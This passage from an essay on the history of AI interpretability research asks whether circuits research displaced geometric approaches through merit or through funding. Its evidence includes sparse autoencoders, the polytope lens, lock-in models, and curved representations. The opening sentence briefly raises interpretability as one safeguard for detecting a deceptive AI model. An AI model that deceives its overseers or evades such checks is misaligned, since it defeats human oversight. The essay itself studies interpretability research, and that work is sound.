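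Nanda had made a more modest case earlier that month, arguing that interpretability would not reliably detect a deceptive model, but neither would any other method, so it was worth having as one safeguard among several. That is a sensible position, but a much smaller promise than funders heard in 2021.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) challenges sparse autoencoders from the geometric side. It divides the activation space of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, into as many as 32,000 overlapping regions, each with a centre and ten directions in which nearby activations tend to vary. These regions are clusters that a statistical method finds in the data, unlike linear regions, which follow exactly from a network's weights. Some covered a broad theme, such as films, and others a single word in different contexts.

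Shafran and colleagues steered a model by moving its activation x part of the way towards the centre μ of a region, replacing x with (1 − α)x + αμ, where α is between 0 and 1. In most settings this worked better than steering with autoencoder features, typically scoring about twice as high for coherent text on the intended subject. In tests of which part of the activations controls a given behaviour, the method did better than a strong method that learns from labelled examples on five of eight tasks. It has not yet been shown to find mechanisms, because knowing where an activation lies does not explain how the model computed it. But regions had outperformed autoencoders, on which the largest interpretability teams had spent years, as a way of describing what a model represents.

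### What researchers knew when they chose

The evidence depends on the date, so the table separates the results each programme had by the end of 2022 from those it had in 2026.

| Test | Circuits, 2022 | Geometry, 2022 | Circuits, 2026 | Geometry, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a named behaviour | Curves, copying, choosing a name | Exact formula for a decision, but no algorithm | Also some behaviour of production models | Concepts as regions, but still no algorithm |
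| Predicts an intervention | In small models | In image generators and training | In production models, often no better than simpler methods | Also in language models, if statistical regions count |
| Works on large current models | Mostly correlations | No | Partly | Partly, through summaries and approximations |
| Gives guarantees | No | For small ReLU networks | For toy transformers | For small ReLU networks |

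The people who committed money early had less evidence for circuits than even the 2022 column shows. Nobody had described an induction head when Anthropic's founders chose interpretability, and the work on the John and Mary sentences came a year after Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals.

The case against geometry was already fairly strong by 2021. Attention had been standard in language models for several years, and it was clear from the definition of a linear region that models with attention do not have them. Hanin and Rolnick had also published their low region counts in 2019. Circuits research had a known obstacle too, but polysemantic neurons only made features hard to find. Someone who cared mainly about language models could reasonably have gambled on circuits, which had not yet failed.

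The attribution graphs of 2025 cannot justify that gamble, because they did not exist when it was made. They are also not independent evidence of merit, because they required a private model, a dictionary of 30 million features and a team that had worked on the problem for years. No geometric project on language models has had similar resources. The statistical method that Shafran and colleagues used dates from 1996, so a well-funded group could have tried it on a transformer long before they did. Shafran's co-author Atticus Geiger works at Goodfire and had led a group with an Open Philanthropy grant, so even this challenge to sparse autoencoders came partly from people whom the growth of circuits research had supported.

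However, resources explain only part of the gap. With more resources, the geometry group might have produced its toxicity detector in 2020 instead of 2023 and turned to clusters of activations sooner. It would still have had to deal with attention layers and an unmanageable number of regions.

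## Which cases separate merit from institutional advantage?

Geometric theory could have lost to circuits research by chance, even if the two had been equally good. In a simple model of how this could happen, each programme starts with one researcher. Newcomers then arrive one at a time, and each meets a random researcher already in the field and joins that researcher's programme.

After two draws, the chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. In general, any particular order of k red and n − k blue draws has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying these gives 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. Every final share is therefore equally likely, and one colour ends up above 90% in about a fifth of runs.

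The outcome depends heavily on the starting numbers. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, one colour passes 90% in fewer than one run in 100,000. If it starts with three red balls and one blue, red ends up in the majority seven times out of eight. A little money at the beginning can therefore have more effect than a lot of money later. But a small difference in quality can also produce a lopsided result. If each red ball is 10% more likely to be drawn than each blue one, red's share approaches 100%. So we can't tell from the dominance of circuits research alone whether an early advantage or higher quality produced it.

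### Lock-in, luck and songs

The economist W. Brian Arthur added personal tastes to this kind of model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In a version with invented numbers, half of all newcomers prefer circuits and half prefer geometry. Newcomers get 10 points for joining the programme they prefer, plus one point for each researcher already in the programme they join. Once circuits has 11 more researchers than geometry, even newcomers who prefer geometry get more points by joining circuits, so geometry never gains another researcher.

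From an even start, each side has the same chance of winning, and the contest takes 121 arrivals on average. If a funder hires five circuits researchers before anyone else arrives, the circuits side's chance of winning rises to 16/22, or 73%. Arthur pointed out that the winner need not be the technology with the better long-term prospects.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argued that an idea in computer science can win because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same job with two such cores and four graphics processors. Neural networks had lacked suitable chips for decades, until companies developed graphics processors, mainly for video games.

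In *The Better Lesson?*, Bastian Rieck, who works on topology in machine learning, makes a similar complaint on behalf of his field. He recalls that Yann LeCun described convolutional networks in 1989, but that they only outperformed established vision methods in 2012. A reviewer in the 1980s could have dismissed them for not scaling. Rieck thinks referees now reject promising mathematical ideas on the same grounds, and wants them to distinguish what current hardware can't do from what no hardware could do. That distinction helps some geometric methods, but no future hardware could list every linear region of a large network.

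For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran the same competition several times. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands, and their downloads served as the measure of quality. The researchers divided the other visitors among eight "worlds", which all started with no downloads, and where people could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

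Popular songs became more popular, and unpopular ones less so, in the worlds where people could see the download counts. Success also became harder to predict, and both effects were stronger when the website ranked the songs by downloads. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

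In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts secretly inverted the song ranking that visitors saw. Many bad songs became popular, but the very best ones gradually recovered. Merit can overcome an early disadvantage if the difference in quality is large and people can judge it for themselves. Judging a research programme can take years, compared with three minutes for a song, so researchers may have more reason than music fans to follow other people's choices.

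Nobody can rerun the history of interpretability, so the nearest substitute is to look for cases where either merit or resources stayed roughly the same.

| Situation | Expected if merit decided | Expected if advantage decided |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher knows both approaches and has good contacts | Chooses circuits because they give better results | Chooses circuits when they bring money or an audience |
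| An alignment team with good contacts tries region geometry | Experiments disappoint, and the team moves on | The idea spreads |
| Two communities use similar methods, but one has more backing | Both grow at similar rates | The one with more backing grows faster and gets the credit |
| Theorists do not depend on alignment money | Few of them build on linear regions | Region geometry does well |
| Circuits methods run into trouble | Circuits teams adopt any geometric ideas that work | Circuits teams stay with their old methods |

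### Olah's years with topology

Chris Olah had tried a geometric approach himself. In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), he considered layers that apply tanh, a smooth function that squeezes every number to between −1 and 1. If such a layer has as many outputs as inputs and its weight matrix is invertible, it stretches and squashes space but never tears or folds it, so holes and links in the data survive.

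A network of this kind with only two neurons per layer therefore cannot separate the disc and ring described earlier, however many layers it has. If a weight matrix is not invertible, the layer flattens the plane and mixes the classes. Olah trained a network of this kind, and it got stuck at about 80% accuracy. Adding a third neuron to the layer made the problem easy.

He hoped this would lead to better networks. He thought classifying photographs might be a matter of untangling curved surfaces, or manifolds, in a space with many dimensions, and that ordinary layers might be bad at it. He took networks that misread 1% of handwritten digits and replaced their final layer with a comparison to the nearest training examples, which lowered the error by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. But when he trained networks for this method from the start, their error rate was 4% to 5% at best. He admitted he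 had made little effort to tune them.

Eleven years later, *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025) drew on Olah's old blog post, and he commented on the new article on Hacker News. He wrote that he had "tried really hard" to understand networks through topology but had made little progress with it after a decade. He said he had had far more success with the ideas that concepts correspond to directions and that connected concepts form circuits.

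Another commenter suggested a possible reason, which is that topology ignores size, and size helps distinguish a tabby cat from a tiger. A third participant replied that distances between raw images are misleading too, because a red drinks can and a stop sign may have similar pixels. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that a network has to learn useful distances, which topology alone can't describe.

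Olah had the attention of influential people before he worked on circuits. In the 2014 post he thanked Dario Amodei, Michael Nielsen and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio for their comments. Amodei later led the company that funded much of the circuits research, and Nielsen helped launch *Distill*. Olah had similar contacts available for geometry and circuits, and he chose the subject he found more productive.

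The main reason for caution is that he gave this account after building his reputation on circuits research for ten years. He had also tested holes and links, not linear regions, and his theorem excludes ReLU because ReLU can fold space. His change of mind is good evidence that a capable researcher wanted topology to work and was disappointed, but we can infer little from it about splines or polytopes.

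In 2014 Olah wondered how networks could separate two linked rings, and topologists continued to study the subject without him. In *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, Ren and Lim (2026) took up a version of his question using the linking number, which is 1 for two interlocked rings and 0 for two separate ones. Bending and stretching the rings can't change this number as long as they don't touch. Ren and Lim concluded that a narrow ReLU network cannot pull the rings apart and has to fold space instead. ICML accepted the paper, so a respected conference was still publishing work on the subject, but the result concerns what narrow networks can do, not what a particular network has learned.

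### Conjecture's polytope lens

Conjecture, a London company that worked on alignment, tested region geometry directly. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued that circuits researchers paid too little attention to the places where neurons switch on and off. They were close to the circuits community themselves. They thanked Olah, Neel Nanda and Paul Christiano for their comments, shared the usual worries about AI, and studied InceptionV1 because circuits researchers had used it.

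Black and colleagues objected to treating features as directions because a direction can change its meaning when the activations grow. In a purely linear network, doubling all the activations in a layer would not change the predicted class. In a real network, it switches some later neurons on or off. When they scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the classifier labeled it a cheetah. A direction therefore has a stable meaning only within some range, and they hoped that the boundaries between polytopes would mark that range.

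They gave each polytope a "spline code" that records which neurons are on. Much as Liu and colleagues did a year later, they treated two polytopes as close if their codes differed in only a few neurons. Close polytopes should process inputs in similar ways, and from this they derived and tested three predictions.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" predicted that small groups of nearby polytopes would have a single meaning. In its experiments, most clusters of activations did have one. Some clusters in InceptionV1 contained one type of animal, and some in GPT-2 Small contained strings of DNA or a particular emotional state. Clustering the polytopes' codes also worked, even though a code records only which neurons are on. In GPT-2's early layers, this grouped "http" with "https", and in later layers it grouped different words for the patients in medical trials.

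They also expected more boundaries between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. They divided the number of differing neurons by the distance between the activations, because pictures of different classes also lie further apart. The resulting density was higher for pictures of different classes in a trained network but not in an untrained one, and the difference grew in layers closer to the output. It was statistically significant (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶) but small.

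The remaining prediction, that a direction would change its meaning where boundaries were dense, was less accurate. Black and colleagues found a dense shell of boundaries as they scaled the activations down towards zero. When they scaled the activations up, the predicted class often changed in places with few boundaries. Dense boundaries seemed to mark only the inner edge of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

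"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" criticises the use of directions to explain networks, but one of its results favours that approach. The paper used a standard method to extract 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2 Small and found that they mostly had one meaning each, even across many polytopes. If directions usually work, tracking billions of polytopes may not be worth the trouble.

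Black and colleagues were "not sure" whether the benefits of polytopes outweighed the drawbacks. They had given up directions that meant the same thing everywhere, and they could not yet break a network down into parts that people could understand separately. They also didn't know how to extend polytopes to attention. Clustering, they explained, is like a dictionary from which the network can use only one entry at a time, whereas a picture may contain a dog, grass and a ball at once. They wanted a dictionary that allowed several entries to be active together, which is what a sparse autoencoder provides.

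In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who had all co-written the polytope paper, posted an interim report, *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*. Sharkey later co-wrote two of the sparse autoencoder papers that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite, one of them with Braun. The three do not seem to have published a separate explanation of why they moved on from polytopes, but the doubts in the polytope paper make the change easy to understand.

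Conjecture's switch from the polytope lens to sparse autoencoders is probably the best single case for merit, because the researchers, employer, motive and audience hardly changed while the method did. The most serious alternative explanation is fashion. Anthropic had published an influential paper on superposition in September 2022, so anyone working on sparse autoencoders could expect an eager readership. The polytope lens also got only a few months of work at one start-up, whereas large teams worked on sparse autoencoders for years before losing confidence in them. Its clusters of polytopes resemble the statistical regions that Shafran and colleagues used in 2026 to steer language models better than autoencoder features could. Conjecture's researchers may therefore have given up on clusters too early, even if they were right to drop exact polytopes.

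### Similar methods with less money

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were interpreting language models before circuits researchers arrived. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the NLP researchers' workshop, BlackboxNLP, was among the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics from its first edition in 2018. The association gave interpretability its own conference track in 2020. These researchers had linked concepts to single neurons, studied what attention heads did, and often checked their conclusions by changing a network's internals.

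The mechanistic community later reused many of these methods, sometimes without knowing it. Nanda's guide to the field credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, though two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. NLP researchers had been publishing on sparse encodings since 2018, five years before Anthropic's first results with sparse autoencoders. In popular guides for newcomers, the reading lists on language models often started with papers from 2021 or 2022, so a student could easily have missed the earlier work.

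The mechanistic interpretability and NLP communities differed more in their backing than in their methods. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, gave millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and student societies at elite universities discussed it over free meals. NLP researchers had conferences and university posts, but no comparable recruitment effort. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that many NLP researchers eventually adopted the "mechanistic" label.

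The history of the label is strong evidence of institutional advantage. The group with better backing got the name, the newcomers and much of the credit, even though another community already had the methods. If methods alone had decided the outcome, newcomers would have joined that community and circuits researchers would have adopted its name.

Some of the growth had other causes, however, including new science from the mechanistic community. NLP researchers had described individual attention heads, and research on induction heads explained how two heads work together. Circuits researchers had also made their name in computer vision, which then had much higher standing in machine learning than NLP. At ICML in 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any of the computational linguistics conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe have both long worked on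 the NLP side, so they have a personal interest in how this history is told, but the dates of the earlier papers don't depend on their opinion.

The same case gives much less support to the idea that funding held back geometric theory. NLP researchers chose to study neurons, attention heads and directions without encouragement from alignment funders, and linear regions never became a main tool for them. They also studied geometric properties of representations, such as how similar two sets of activations are, so they were not opposed to geometry. Part of the reason may be that many of them started with LSTMs, an older kind of language network that has no exact linear regions either. Still, two communities with different funding both worked with features and components, which suggests that these were easier to use on language models.

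### Theorists with their own funding

If alignment money had kept region geometry small, it should have done better among university theorists, who had large grants of their own. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, offer a recent view from that community. The 14 authors, mostly at universities and research institutes, set out five lines of research that they think will add up to a theory:

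- simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly
- networks of infinite width or depth
- simple laws that describe measurements such as the error on new data
- the effects of training settings such as the learning rate
- patterns that recur across different networks and datasets

None of these is about linear regions or splines. Much of the region counting was motivated by the question of expressivity, which Simon and colleagues treat as more or less settled. They call it "apparent" that deep learning is expressive enough, and they want to know how training selects one good function from so many.

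One of their two standard models, the deep linear network, shows that this question has little to do with regions. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and there is no ReLU, so the whole network is a single linear map with exactly one linear region throughout training. Yet its training is complicated, because the weights multiply one another. The network learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later, much as ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complex ones.

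Simon and colleagues also list ten open problems. One is whether networks prefer simple functions and, if so, how to measure simplicity. They name several candidate measures, including the size of the weights and the length of the shortest program that computes the function, but not the number of regions. They cite Boris Hanin, but for his work on the ratio of a network's width to its depth.

Simon and colleagues treat circuits research very differently. They compare their proposed theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they discuss separately how the two could help each other. One of their open problems is to define a feature exactly. They also write that mechanistic interpretability is still mostly qualitative and closely associated with Anthropic and the AI safety community, so they are not simply repeating the field's publicity.

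Region geometry was therefore marginal even for theorists who didn't depend on alignment funders or circuits teams, at least in this group. That is fairly strong evidence against blaming those funders for its marginal position. But the 14 authors are promoting their own approach, which concentrates on training, and another group might have given splines a chapter. University theory also has sponsors and fashions. Three of the authors work at the Flatiron Institute, which is part of the Simons Foundation, one of the two funders of the $20 million awarded in 2020. A different institutional advantage, favouring physicists and statisticians, could have worked against region geometry in university theory.

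### A geometric theory that alignment funders liked

Simon and colleagues discuss one geometric programme with alignment funding, singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It describes the space of a network's possible weights rather than the space of its inputs, and in particular the size and shape of the set of good solutions.

Suppose a network with two weights computes f(x) = w₁w₂x, and the right answer is always 0. Every setting with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 is perfect, so the perfect settings form a cross. The point where the two lines meet is a singularity. Ordinary statistical theory does not apply here because it assumes a single best setting at the bottom of a smooth bowl.

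The difference affects how easy it is to find a good solution. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, w₁w₂ is within 0.01 of zero for about 5.6% of settings (0.01 × (1 + ln 100)). In an ordinary model with one best setting in the middle of the same square, only about 0.008% of settings (π × 0.01²/4) are within 0.01 of the best one. Watanabe's theory treats a solution as simpler when it has more near-perfect settings around it. Researchers use this to predict when a network will suddenly switch from one kind of solution to another during training.

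Timaeus, a non-profit founded in 2023 to apply singular learning theory to AI safety, raised some of its first money on Manifund. In 2025, Open Philanthropy asked for research that tested the theory on real training. Alignment funders evidently had no objection to abstract mathematics as such, since they were willing to pay for difficult geometry whose practical value was still uncertain.

There are two good explanations for why alignment funders supported singular learning theory but not linear regions. The theory had advocates inside the alignment community, and Simon and colleagues describe developmental interpretability, the programme that applies it, as having grown out of mechanistic interpretability. The theory also suits transformers, because it doesn't require a network to be piecewise linear. One case can't separate the institutional explanation from the scientific one. This case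 also came late, when alignment funders had more money and more reason to look for alternatives. It is mainly useful for ruling out a general prejudice against geometry.

### Curved representations

Circuits researchers eventually returned to geometry on their own. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that some language models arrange the days of the week and months of the year in circles. In October 2025, Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and others at Anthropic, including Olah, published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to start a new line in text with a fixed line width.

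To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the current line. Gurnee and colleagues found that it represents the count as a position along a curve in its activation space. Attention heads then twist this curve to align it with a similar curve for the line width, which lets the model detect when the line is nearly full. Sparse features split the curve into overlapping pieces, each active over a range of counts. That description was accurate, but the curve made it much easier to see what the model was doing.

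Goodfire has since published a series of articles on such shapes. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* presents "neural geometry" as a route to understanding and controlling AI, and compares the structures inside models to the colour wheel, road networks and family trees. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in announcing a promising new direction, but Gurnee and colleagues had supported this direction with at least one detailed mechanism.

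These results have little to do with counting linear regions. Suppose that a network puts the months around a circle like the hours on a clock, with month m at the point (cos 30m°, sin 30m°). To add four months, it only has to turn the circle by 120 degrees:

(x, y) → (x cos 120° − y sin 120°, x sin 120° + y cos 120°)

This correctly moves November to March. It is a single linear map, so a network with only one linear region could do the whole calculation. Adding thousands of useless neurons to the network would multiply its regions without changing the circle. The circle is also just as easy to find in a network without exact regions.

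Regions could matter in a harder version of the task, where the number of months to add also varies. The network then has to multiply coordinates together, which a ReLU network can only approximate with flat pieces. A geometric theorist could usefully study how many pieces it needs. But researchers found these curves by examining activations, and didn't need to know where the regions were.

According to Simon and colleagues, discoveries of this kind have prompted academic theorists to explain the shapes from correlations in the training data. Rieck describes a related success outside the circuits community, published at NeurIPS. His group measured the number of independent directions in which a language model's representations vary around each token. They used this to predict when further training would be a waste and to detect when a model had begun to memorise its data.

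Circuits teams adopted geometric ideas when those ideas helped to explain a mechanism, as one would expect if merit decided what they studied. This makes a closed community an unlikely explanation for the neglect of linear regions. But there is also a hint of institutional advantage, because Olah wrote about manifolds in 2014 and NLP researchers studied the geometry of representations for years, yet the subject became prominent in interpretability only after well-funded teams took it up. Perhaps the field's concentration on single directions delayed it. The strongest objection to this is that nobody could have found a curve for counting characters before there were language models that counted them, and Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find their circles. The tools of circuits research probably helped geometry more here than the popularity of circuits research had hurt it.
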